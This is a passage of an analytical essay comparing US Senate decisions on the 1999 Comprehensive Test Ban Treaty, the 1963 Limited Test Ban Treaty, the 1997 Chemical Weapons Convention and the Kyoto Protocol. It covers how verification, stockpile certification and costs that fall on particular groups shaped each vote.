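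### Why a permanent, zero-yield ban required near-certainty

The treaty had no end date, which made small doubts matter more. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a fault in the warheads that only a nuclear test could resolve. The chance of at least one such fault is just under 10% over ten years and about 39% over fifty. A senator could reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second without changing their mind about the weapons or the scientists.

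The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008) collects statements from the 1999 debate that follow this reasoning. Six former defense secretaries warned that after thirty years without tests, the country would depend on people who had never designed or tested a weapon. Senator Warner wanted proof "beyond any reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction, because the decision might bind the country forever. Few forecasts of how complex machinery will perform decades later could meet that standard.

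American negotiators started with softer terms but later gave them up. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, they proposed the ten-year exit because the Energy Department would vouch for the warheads for only ten years. *The Status of Negotiations*, an American government summary, dates the proposal's withdrawal to January 1995.

The United States also gave up small tests. The Clinton administration decided in 1993 not to seek permission for explosions of up to one kiloton, but it still defined "zero" to include explosions equal to four pounds of TNT, enough for a particular safety test. Until April 1995, Britain and France wanted the ban to allow safety tests in exceptional circumstances. The Independent's *US backs end to nuclear testing* reported that Clinton rejected a Pentagon request that summer to allow explosions of up to 500 tons. In *Remarks Announcing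 Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (1995), he committed the United States to a "true zero yield" ban, which he thought would speed up the talks.

A zero limit made the treaty easier to negotiate and harder to verify. If the ban had applied only to explosions large enough for the monitoring network to detect, the network would have caught any violation that the tester did not muffle. Robinson favored something close to this if the treaty bound everyone to the same limit. But governments that had given up nuclear weapons would have seen the nuclear powers reserve a right to keep running small tests. Opponents also complained that the treaty's text did not define a nuclear explosion. Lugar said Russia believed it could run tiny experiments that the United States thought the treaty prohibited.

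A member could withdraw from the treaty if its "supreme national interests" required it, and Clinton's sixth safeguard depended on that clause. The clause made the ban less permanent than its critics implied. But Caspar Weinberger, a former defense secretary, doubted that a president would ever use it, and a president who did would have to tell the world that American weapons had a serious fault.

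### Who would pay and who would benefit

Robinson said the "real crux of the dilemma" was the choice between slowing other countries' weapons and accepting a similar penalty on America's own. The United States would certainly give up testing as soon as the treaty took effect, but what it received in return would depend on decisions by China, Russia, Pakistan and North Korea. Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Texas Republican, said in a *Senate Floor Speech* that the United States would stop testing because it abides by treaties, and that rogue nations would not. Robinson thought a treaty that barred the United States from all testing while others tested just below the detectable level would put the country at an "intolerable disadvantage".

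The burden on the United States was less certain than this suggests, though. It would definitely have given up the right to test, but any damage to its arsenal was a forecast, and Browne thought other countries' doubts about American weapons would matter more in twenty or thirty years than they did then. The United States also had less to lose from a freeze than any other country. It had carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions, while China had carried out 45. A ban would have held other countries to what they had already learned from testing, and the United States had learned the most. This was probably the best answer to the complaint about unequal burdens, at least for Russia and China.

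That answer was weaker for new nuclear powers, a subject on which the two sides agreed more than their speeches suggested. Robinson said a country could build a few basic weapons without testing, as South Africa had, but would probably need tests to develop a powerful and varied arsenal. Cohen's argument about confidence in designs is compatible with that. A test ban could slow a country's progress toward such an arsenal while doing little to stop it from building basic weapons.

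### The warheads since 1999

The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992. At a Senate hearing in 2026, the Democratic senator Jack Reed said that the laboratories' directors had certified for 25 consecutive years that the country had no technical need to resume testing, according to CNDP's *US Senate warns of China's nuclear capabilities hours before Xi-Trump summit*. Robinson had warned that the hard period would come "two to four administrations from now", and that period has passed.

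A National Academy of Sciences committee reported in 2002 that the United States could keep its existing weapons safe and reliable without testing if it paid for the necessary people and facilities. A second committee concluded in 2012 that the country was better able than ever to maintain its stockpile and to detect other countries' tests. The fear that plutonium cores might soon fail together also eased after JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, judged in 2006 that the cores of most warhead types would last at least a century.

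Opponents have not accepted that this settles the matter. Some argue that each repair moves a warhead a little further from the tested design, so confidence based on old tests gradually runs out. That argument has grown weaker with each certification. In *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2011), Baker Spring of the conservative Heritage Foundation wrote that the weapons complex had grown weaker since 1999 and that the Obama administration was making things worse by refusing to develop new warheads. A record of maintaining old warheads cannot answer his complaint about new ones, because that complaint is about what weapons the country needs.

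Certification means that the people responsible have found no fault they could not fix or explain. It does not prove that the weapons would work in a war, and it is weaker evidence than a test explosion. But the critics predicted that the directors would eventually be unable to give even this assurance, and so far the directors have given it.

The United States has faced this risk even though it refused the treaty, because it has relied on stewardship throughout, as it would have if it had ratified. The vote preserved the legal freedom to resume testing, but no president has used it so far.

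### What the network caught and what it could not settle

North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected all six. It was still incomplete when it detected the first, which was smaller than a kiloton by most estimates. According to Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO (2026), which runs the network from Vienna, it can now detect explosions of about 500 tons or more anywhere. That threshold is lower than the one-kiloton target and much lower than Lugar's estimate of a few kilotons.

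North Korea's tests were easy to detect, however, because it announced them, held them at one site and wanted the world to know about them. They are therefore poor evidence of whether the network could catch a government trying to hide its tests.

An event in western China is closer to that trial. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it in a cavity. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the network recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. Floyd said they were far below the 500-ton level and that nobody could confidently establish their cause from the network's data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm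 nor refute the charge. Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, sets out the American reasoning for ruling out earthquakes and mining. China calls the accusation groundless.

Robinson had predicted this in 1999, when he said that some small events would never have a definitive interpretation. Muffling adds to the difficulty by making an explosion look smaller. According to the 2012 Academy report, the best result on record, in a salt dome, reduced an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 70. The committee estimated that muffling in hard rock would reduce it by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-ton test would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Near known test sites, where analysts have records of earlier explosions for comparison, the network may detect explosions of a few tons or less, but it may not be able to identify them.

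Supporters reply that the treaty's inspections would help but cannot be used until it enters into force. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball blames the present uncertainty partly on the United States and the eight other countries whose ratification is still needed. An inspection might not have settled the 2020 case, though. Thirty council members would have had to approve it on the basis of a faint signal, and NORSAR could not determine the location precisely. If China did test, the possibility of an inspection might still have deterred it.

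The dispute is then over how useful a tiny test would be. The 2012 committee thought explosions under 100 tons could help a country check the safety of its weapons or develop simple low-yield ones, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help it improve some designs. The 2002 committee had judged that the worst case without a ban, in which more countries could develop advanced weapons, was more dangerous than the worst case under one, in which a few governments cheated below the detectable level. The critics were right that a zero limit can't be verified for the smallest tests, but they have had less success showing that such tests would change the balance of power.

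### Whether the ban slowed the spread

The CTBTO reports that countries have tested nuclear weapons on ten occasions since the treaty opened for signature in 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. India and Pakistan tested on four of those occasions, all in May 1998, before the Senate voted. North Korea tested on the other six.

None of these three countries has signed the treaty. Supporters can say that no signatory has openly broken the ban. Opponents can say that the ban has restrained only governments that did not want to test and has not stopped those that did, as Lugar expected. The number of tests fits both claims, because governments chose for themselves whether to sign. Cohen and Robinson agreed that new nuclear powers improve their weapons by testing. North Korea's record fits this view, since its sixth explosion was, by most estimates, more than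 a hundred times as powerful as its first.

Spring argued in 2011 that proliferation had worsened since the vote, citing Iran, North Korea and Pakistan. Kimball calls the treaty one of the most successful nonproliferation agreements of the nuclear age. Neither can show what American ratification would have changed, because the United States never ratified the treaty. The Senate's refusal did not lead the established nuclear powers to begin a new round of testing. This suggests that the moratorium and the signatures could do much to prevent testing without the treaty being in force, though it does not show that they will continue to.

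### American testing policy in 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump said that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that he gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy tests the warheads, which it does constantly without nuclear explosions. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests, and others took it to mean missile tests. A few days later Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

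Wright has since been less definite. At the 2026 hearing, Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada, where the old test site is, asked him to rule out an explosive test. He answered that the decision belonged to the commander in chief.

The administration has justified its position by accusing others. According to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), Trump has said that Russia and China are both testing, and both deny it. DiNanno mentioned Trump's announcement immediately before he described the alleged Chinese test, and Beijing replied that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports an American complaint that China will not allow seismic stations as close to its test site as the United States allows near its own in Nevada. Kimball noted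 in October 2026 that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations against either country. *30 years later* (2026), from IPPNW, an international physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, goes further and states that every signatory is complying.

The government has also worked on detecting small nuclear tests better. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons program, set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada for this purpose (NNSA, 2026). A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the administration was seeking an arrangement for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Such visits could address some of the doubts about small tests without a Senate vote.

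Calls to resume testing continue, for reasons that hardly came up in 1999. In November 2026 Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, urged new tests to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear attack (Bolt, 2026, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing*). The usual objection is that other countries would follow. Losey (2025), in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, reported that specialists agreed renewed American testing would give rivals a chance to catch up. This is the old argument that a freeze favors the country with the most experience. By early December 2026 the United States had not resumed explosive testing.

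The treaty now has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, the latest from Tonga on 7 July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing Treaty universalisation* (2026). (Woolf's figure of 183 ratifications in 2015 appears to be a count of signatures.) Of the 44 countries that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, nine are missing: the United States, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even if the Senate approved the treaty, the other eight countries would still need to ratify it.

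## Two arms treaties the Senate approved, in 1963 and 1997

On 24 September 1963 the Senate voted 80 to 19 for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. On 24 April 1997 it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26, two and a half years before it rejected another nuclear test ban in 1999. Senators raised many of the same objections in all three debates, so comparing the two approvals with the rejection helps to show how much the distance of the danger mattered in 1999.

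### Fallout in milk and teeth

From 1953 to 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). In 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the radiation contributed to one man's death. A testing moratorium began in 1958 but collapsed in 1961, and the two superpowers then tested more than 200 weapons in two years.

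The fallout contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats much like calcium. Rain carried it onto pasture, cows ate the grass, and children who drank the milk stored the strontium in their bones and teeth. In late 1958 a citizens' committee in St. Louis and scientists at Washington University began asking parents for their children's baby teeth, and eventually collected about 300,000. In 1963 they announced that children's uptake of strontium-90 had risen thirty-fold since 1951, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. Eric Reiss, a physician at the university, presented the survey's results to the Senate in support of the treaty (Mangano, 2011, *Incisors in the heartland*).

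Kennedy and the Senate could not have known of the larger, fifty-fold rise in strontium-90 in children born in 1963, because those children did not lose their baby teeth until years after the vote. UNC Gillings School's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* (2021) describes that rise and implies that Kennedy and the Senate knew of it.

Fallout was both a near and a distant threat. The strontium was already in the milk and could be measured in teeth, but any cancers would appear years later and would be hard to tell from cancers with other causes. In his televised *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* on 26 July 1963, the day after negotiators finished the treaty, Kennedy conceded that the number of sick children might seem "statistically small" beside natural hazards, but said that even one death should matter. A federal study completed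 in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have killed more than 11,000 Americans.

### The Cuban crisis and Kennedy's campaign

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both governments more eager for a treaty. In a televised address, Kennedy reminded Americans that he had reported to them three times in two and a half years that the two countries were on the verge of military confrontation. He said a full nuclear exchange could kill more than 300 million people in under an hour.

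By the time the Senate voted, however, few Americans still named Cuba as the country's most important problem. The share who did fell from 31% soon after the crisis to 3% by September 1963, according to *Poll Trends*, a collection of survey results. People may have stayed afraid of nuclear war without mentioning Cuba, but the crisis probably did more to bring Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to an agreement than to push senators to approve it.

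One of Kennedy's main reasons for wanting a test ban was his fear that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, a danger about as remote as the one Clinton would cite in 1999. In his speech he listed it after fallout and the risk of war, and he asked the public to join the debate on behalf of children and grandchildren who "have no lobby here in Washington". Kennedy made this appeal sixty days before the Senate voted, whereas Clinton gave his radio address on the test ban four days before the 1999 vote.

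Public opinion in 1963 looked much as it would in 1999. A July poll found that 73% of Americans supported a test ban (Harris, 1963: *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*). Yet Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, told the Senate that her mail from across the country ran more than eight to one against the treaty, while letters from Maine favored it by two to one (Congressional Record, 1963). If the polls were right, she reasoned, the treaty's opponents cared enough to write and its supporters did not. She called the debate highly emotional and complained that people on the far left were accusing opponents of poisoning children's milk.

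Smith voted no. She pointed out that Kennedy had already promised not to test in the open air as long as the Soviet Union didn't, so the vote would not change whether the United States tested there. Opponents could have made much the same argument in 1999, when the United States was observing its own moratorium.

### What the Joint Chiefs obtained

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had the power to sink the treaty by testifying against it. In April 1963 they still argued that the United States needed to test "in all environments" to stay ahead. They agreed to support the limited ban on four conditions, which became known as safeguards. The Congressional Research Service reprints them:

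- an aggressive program of underground tests to improve American weapons;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly;
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Senators wanted assurances on these points from the president himself. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, and Everett Dirksen, the Republican minority leader, met with Kennedy and suggested a letter. Kennedy (1963) gave eight assurances in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, beginning with a promise that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward". Others dealt with matters the treaty barely touched, such as Soviet troops in Cuba and the status of East Germany.

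The Pentagon made promises in secret too. Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric wrote to Richard Russell, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, that officials were preparing larger and more elaborate underground tests and would make their seismic network about twice as sensitive. Russell voted against the treaty anyway. An editorial note to Gilpatric's letter, published as *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense*, records that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told White House staff that August that he wanted to leave the definition of an underground test vague, because nobody knew what tests the country would need in ten years. In 1999, opponents of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty treated its lack of a definition of a nuclear explosion as a defect.

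Historians disagree about how much the safeguards mattered to the result. The Congressional Research Service credits Kennedy's assurances with winning over Dirksen and, through him, the Senate. Bunn and Rhinelander (1999), in *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End*, say that the treaty lacked two-thirds support until Dirksen endorsed it two days before the vote. But Dirksen had put Kennedy's letter into the Senate record on 11 September, almost two weeks before the vote. Smith called approval a foregone conclusion from the start, and Time's *Foreign Relations* reported that only the size of the majority had been in doubt. The treaty got 14 more votes than it needed, so it could have passed without Dirksen and several colleagues, though it might not have passed if the Chiefs had openly opposed it.

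### A ban that left the laboratories working

The 1963 treaty put a fairly small burden on the United States. Underground tests were more expensive, and the country gave up some experiments it could only do in the open air. Opponents feared that the Soviet Union would keep its lead in very large bombs and that it knew more about how high-altitude explosions blind radar. Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, answered that progress is harder for the country that is ahead. The Soviet Union was behind in smaller weapons and would have caught up faster if it could test them anywhere.

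Underground testing proved more useful than many people had expected. In 1971 a Pentagon official told Congress that without it, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only a fraction as effective. The United States came to need atmospheric tests so little that President Ford relaxed the promise to stay ready for them in 1976, and Congress barred spending on that readiness in 1993. Burr and Montford regard the treaty as a public health success that also furthered the arms race by making underground tests routine. People who wanted an end to nuclear weapons development therefore bore much of the sacrifice required for the treaty's approval.

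The treaty was also easy to enforce. Kennedy said it covered only tests that "we ourselves can police", since explosions in the air and water leave unmistakable traces. The day before the final vote, John Tower, a Texas Republican, proposed delaying the treaty until it included on-site inspections. The Senate rejected his proposal by 76 to 16, according to Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129* (1963).

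Kennedy had wanted a complete ban, and how that effort failed is the best evidence in the 1963 case on whether the threat's distance mattered. The United States had treated eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet soil as enough, and Kennedy would have considered five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three, then withdrew the offer. The Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) restates the Joint Chiefs' June conclusion that a complete ban would endanger national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect and provided for adequate on-site checks. Within weeks the Chiefs accepted the limited ban.

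A complete ban would have ended fallout just as surely as the limited ban and done more to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Its benefits were at least as large and as near, so the distance of the threat cannot explain why the Chiefs would accept only the limited ban. They must have refused a complete ban because of the harm to the American weapons program and the difficulty of detecting cheating. The Senate never voted on a complete ban in 1963, so this comparison shows how the Chiefs judged the two proposals and only suggests how senators would have.

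### The chemical weapons bargain

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. It also requires them to destroy their existing stocks and to allow inspections, including of private chemical plants. Ronald Reagan's administration began the negotiations, George H. W. Bush's administration signed the treaty in January 1993, and Bill Clinton then sought the Senate's approval.

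The threat of chemical weapons was closer than that of a new nuclear power, but still uncertain. Supporters named Syria, Libya, Iran, Iraq and North Korea as countries that might build chemical weapons, which overlaps with the list Lugar gave in 1999 for nuclear weapons. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway. The Senate formally found that the convention would not have prevented that attack. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* objects that the convention requires members to outlaw such conduct by individuals, and that Japanese police had no law allowing them to act against the cult before the attack.

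The United States had little to lose militarily, because it was getting rid of its chemical weapons anyway. Congress had already ordered them destroyed by 2004, ahead of the convention's 2007 deadline. One senator told colleagues that opposition was "not based on the notion" that the country would keep these weapons, according to the Congressional Record.

The Chemical Weapons Convention placed its main new burden on chemical companies, which would have to file declarations and admit inspectors. Yet their principal trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, lobbied for approval. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, so American exporters stood to lose foreign customers if the Senate refused. The weapons laboratories had no comparable reason to want the 1963 test ban.

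Senators also faced a deadline, because the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had ratified it, and they had to decide by then whether to join as an original member. The test ban could not take effect without American ratification, so a senator could delay it indefinitely without leaving the country outside a working treaty.

The administration spent months negotiating conditions with Republican senators whom Lott had chosen. Accounts of the bargain put the number of conditions anywhere from two dozen to nearly thirty. Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, gives the official figure of 28. The negotiators had drafted 33, and the Senate dropped five that would have kept Clinton from ratifying. Many of the rest answered particular objections:

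| Objection | Condition |
|---|---|
| Inspectors might search businesses unlawfully | Officials must get a warrant if the owner refuses entry |
| Inspectors might steal trade secrets | Samples taken in the United States must stay in American laboratories |
| The treaty might hurt industry | The president must certify each year that it does not significantly harm legitimate business |
| Members might have to help Iran or Cuba | The United States will give such countries only medical aid |
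| The inspection agency might cost too much | A $25 million cap on the regular annual contribution |

These terms had drawbacks. The United States could lose its vote in the inspection agency if it withheld dues, and other countries could question its interpretation of the ban on using riot-control gas in war. Clinton accepted all 28 conditions but noted that none could change his powers under the Constitution.

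Helms and other opponents were not satisfied. Helms told the Senate that the former defense secretaries Dick Cheney, Caspar Weinberger, James Schlesinger and Donald Rumsfeld had testified against the convention, and that more than 50 generals, admirals and former officials also opposed it. Weinberger and Schlesinger would later oppose the test ban too. But the convention had Republican sponsors that the test ban lacked. Bob Dole, who had run against Clinton the year before, endorsed it at the White House, and many people called it the "Bush Treaty". The week before the vote, the Senate had passed a separate bill against chemical weapons, so senators could vote against the convention and still show concern about the threat.

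Lott announced his support only on the day of the vote, when Clinton wrote to him that he would be prepared to withdraw from the convention if other members used it to spread chemical weapons. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted yes (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 51*). *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (National Center for Public Policy Research, 1997) lists Lott among the 29, along with Domenici and Hagel, who both later opposed the test ban.

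Conservatives attacked Lott so fiercely for this vote that he repeatedly told Democrats he would never risk that reaction again. Inhofe complained that Lott would rather make a bad deal than no deal. The 1997 approval therefore made the next treaty harder to approve, although Democrats expected Lott to bargain again.

### Comparing the three votes

| | Limited test ban, 1963 | Chemical weapons, 1997 | Full test ban, 1999 |
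|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 80–19 | 74–26 | 48–51 |
| Votes needed | 66 | 67 | 67 |
| Republicans in favor | 25 | 29 | 4 |
| Senate majority | Democratic | Republican | Republican |
| Administration that signed | Democratic | Republican | Democratic |

The 1997 and 1999 votes are the closer comparison. Clinton was president for both, Lott led the Senate, Helms chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and the parties' strength had hardly changed. The dangers were about equally distant, and the Indian and Pakistani tests had, if anything, brought the nuclear one closer. Distance therefore explains little of the fall in Republican support, from 29 votes for the chemical treaty to four for the test ban. The chemical treaty banned weapons the country was already destroying, while the test ban would have permanently ended a kind of test that many Republicans thought the arsenal might need. The 1963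 treaty had still allowed the United States to design new warheads and test them underground.

Differences other than cost could also explain the outcomes, and three votes are too few to show which ones mattered. Clinton went through an impeachment trial between the two later votes, and Republican administrations had negotiated the chemical treaty. Bunn and Rhinelander could think of only one important security treaty since the 1940s that a Democratic administration had negotiated and the Senate had approved, the 1963 ban. They overlooked the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit and which the Senate approved 88 to 0 in 1967 under Lyndon Johnson. Nuclear weapons in orbit were a remote danger, and the United States had no plans to put any there.

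## The Kyoto Protocol and the US Senate

The Senate's first climate treaty, the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, was almost as easy to accept as the Outer Space Treaty because it didn't require any country to cut emissions by a specific amount. Its members agreed to keep greenhouse gases, which trap heat in the atmosphere, from building up to a dangerous level. They promised policies to limit their emissions, and the industrial countries aimed to return to their 1990 levels by 2000.

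President George H. W. Bush signed the convention in Rio de Janeiro on 12 June 1992 and sent it to the Senate on 8 September. The Senate consented less than a month later, on 7 October. In *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification for the United Nations Framework*, Bush (1992) noted that the United States was the first industrialized country to ratify it.

Mitch McConnell, a Kentucky Republican, welcomed the convention. According to the Congressional Record's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), he thought Bush's cost-effective approach would preserve jobs while protecting the environment. Five years later, McConnell warned that the next climate agreement could "cripple our economic potential". The danger was no more remote by then. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments review climate science, had found "a discernible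 human influence on global climate". But the new agreement would require emissions cuts, and a Democratic president was now negotiating it.

### The Berlin Mandate

By the mid-1990s most industrial countries were on course to miss the voluntary goal, the United States by 10 to 13%. Jon Kyl, who later organized the opposition to the test ban, told senators that Britain would reach it only because it had switched from subsidized coal to North Sea gas, and that Germany would because it could count the emissions saved by replacing old East German power plants.

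In April 1995 the convention's members met in Berlin and decided to negotiate stronger commitments by December 1997. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, applied only to the industrial countries listed in the convention's Annex I. The other 129 members, including China, India, Mexico, Brazil and South Korea, would take on no new commitments. In July 1996 Tim Wirth, the under secretary of state who led the American side of the talks, first called for legally binding limits on the industrial countries.

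A serious argument for the exemption was that the industrial countries were richer and had put most of the extra greenhouse gas into the air. Wirth told senators that the United States had 4% of the world's people and produced 20% of its carbon emissions. He compared the effort to a rowboat in which Americans should "pull a heavier oar at the beginning". McConnell answered that pulling harder on one oar makes a boat go in circles.

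Hovi and colleagues report that at a House hearing in March 1995, before the Berlin meeting, legislators asked for reassurance that the United States would not sign a treaty that left out major emitters. When the administration accepted the Berlin Mandate anyway, many senators felt ignored.

### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

On 12 June 1997 Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a sense-of-the-Senate resolution, a non-binding statement of the Senate's opinion. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997) gives its text. It advised the United States not to sign any climate agreement that

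- required new limits on emissions from the industrial countries, unless it also required "new specific scheduled commitments" from developing countries within the same compliance period; or
- would seriously harm the American economy.

The sponsors also wanted the president to submit any treaty with an explanation of the laws it would require and a detailed analysis of its cost.

Sixty-five senators had sponsored the resolution by the time it reached the floor on Friday, 25 July. They debated it for two hours. Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican who got two minutes to speak, complained that his colleagues wanted to catch their planes at noon. Many others put written statements into the Congressional Record (1997). The Senate then adopted the resolution by 95 votes to none.

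Business, labor and farm groups, which often oppose one another, all disliked the proposed treaty. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, testified against it, as did the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Farm Bureau. Eighteen farm organizations had already written to President Clinton to warn of limits on diesel fuel, fertilizer and livestock. McConnell said 25,000 people in Kentucky had jobs tied directly to coal. Barbara Mikulski, a Maryland Democrat, gave jobs as her only reason for supporting the resolution. These were the concentrated costs that Putnam's theory would predict, and they fell in enough states to worry senators of both parties.

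These groups argued on climate grounds as well as economic ones. Carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a factory releases it. If a treaty raised energy prices only in rich countries, steel or cement makers could move to countries with no limits, and their emissions would move with them. Hagel cited a draft study of six heavy industries, prepared for the Energy Department, which mainly found that limits would shift output and jobs abroad without reducing emissions much. A senator deeply worried about warming could therefore still refuse a treaty that set no limits for China.

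### A questionable need and a certain harm

Hagel opened the debate by calling the need for the treaty "questionable" and saying that "the harm that it would cause is certain". Probably no other senator stated the choice between immediate harm and a distant danger as plainly. He relied on scientists who doubted the forecasts of warming and argued that nobody should adopt a solution before being certain there was a problem.

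But the treaty's economic harm was a forecast too. Charles River Associates, a consulting firm Hagel cited, had estimated that the administration's plans would eliminate 250,000 jobs, according to an article he put into the Congressional Record. The AFL-CIO expected to lose between 1.25 and 1.5 million jobs, and Wendell Ford, a Kentucky Democrat, spoke of 600,000 a year. Hagel rejected climate models because their results varied, yet he accepted economic models whose results varied just as much. He also complained, with good reason, that the administration had promised its own economic analysis for more than a year and then given up on it.

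Several senators argued that uncertainty was a reason to act. Bob Kerrey, Hagel's Democratic colleague from Nebraska, quoted the economist William Nordhaus, who warned that by the time the truth became clear the damage might be irreversible. Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut noted that greenhouse gases stay in the air for decades or centuries and that the climate responds slowly. By the time proof arrived, more warming would therefore be unavoidable.

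Max Baucus, a Montana Democrat, said that democracies struggle most with threats that build gradually, although "we deal well with immediate crises". He voted for the resolution and hoped it would raise public interest enough for the country to act without a crisis.

### Why Byrd and Kerry voted the same way

Byrd told the Senate that he had lived long enough to see the weather change and that the evidence justified acting at once. But he represented a coal state, and he called the decision in Berlin to exempt developing countries a "fundamental blunder". By 2015, he said, China would burn 42% of the world's coal and the United States 16%. He did not want to kill the treaty, but he said he would join in "the assassination of the treaty" if it came back with developing countries "off the hook". He also reminded the administration that the Constitution gives the Senate a right to advise on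 treaties as well as to consent to them.

John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, had declined to sponsor the resolution because he feared its wording might kill the treaty. He supported it after talks with Byrd's staff convinced him that developing countries would have to start when rich countries did, but could take some years longer to reach their goals. He saw the vote as being about how to cut emissions, "not whether", and thought a tougher negotiating position would produce a treaty the Senate could approve. He also warned his colleagues that some sponsors wanted no treaty at all.

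The sponsors disagreed with one another during the same debate. Kerry wanted the treaty to allow emissions trading, in which a country that cuts more than it must can sell the surplus to one that cuts less. Hagel said he opposed trading in any form. Byrd then told Kerry that trading was a tool American negotiators might explore. Kyl said some senators thought the resolution demanded identical limits for every country, while others thought it required only a shared timetable. Byrd had said it did not mean identical commitments, but McConnell spoke as if it did.

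The 95 votes are therefore good evidence that the Senate would refuse a treaty that exempted China, but they do not show that 67 senators would have approved one that included it. Kyl thought the resolution too weak and presumed that many of its supporters rejected binding limits under any circumstances. Thirty-four such senators would have been enough to block a treaty that met both of the resolution's conditions.

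### What the United States accepted in Kyoto

Negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. It required the United States to cut its emissions of six greenhouse gases to an average of 7% below their 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Forests that absorb carbon counted toward the target, and some gases used a later base year, so the administration said the real cut was closer to 3%.

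Both numbers understate the effort, because emissions had kept growing. Byrd later said they were at least 11% above the 1990 level by the late 1990s. Going from 111% to 93% of the 1990 level is a cut of about 16%, and further growth would have made it larger by 2010.

The American delegation promised deeper cuts than it had intended. It held out for a target equal to the 1990 emissions level until Vice President Al Gore arrived in Kyoto and told it "to show more flexibility". A German interviewee told Hovi and colleagues that the Europeans took this to mean they could get a deal on their own terms.

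They got only some of their terms. The United States won emissions trading and credits for companies that pay for cleaner projects in developing countries, which Byrd praised in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1998). But China had clearly refused a request for binding commitments, and the administration still had no detailed analysis of the treaty's cost. Byrd concluded that the protocol met neither of the Senate's conditions and had virtually no chance of a two-thirds vote.

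### Signed but never sent

Clinton agreed that the Senate would not approve the treaty as it stood. He said he would not submit it without "meaningful participation from key developing countries", and his officials spent the next year seeking it. They proposed voluntary emissions targets that would rise and fall with a country's economy. In November 1998 Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, announced that his country would accept an emissions limit, and within 24 hours the United States signed the protocol.

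No large developing country followed. A former official told Hovi and colleagues that without commitments from such countries, the Senate would have "shredded" the treaty. The official said the White House could have won over a few senators, but not enough. Clinton left office in January 2001 without sending the treaty to the Senate.

### From $7 billion to $397 billion

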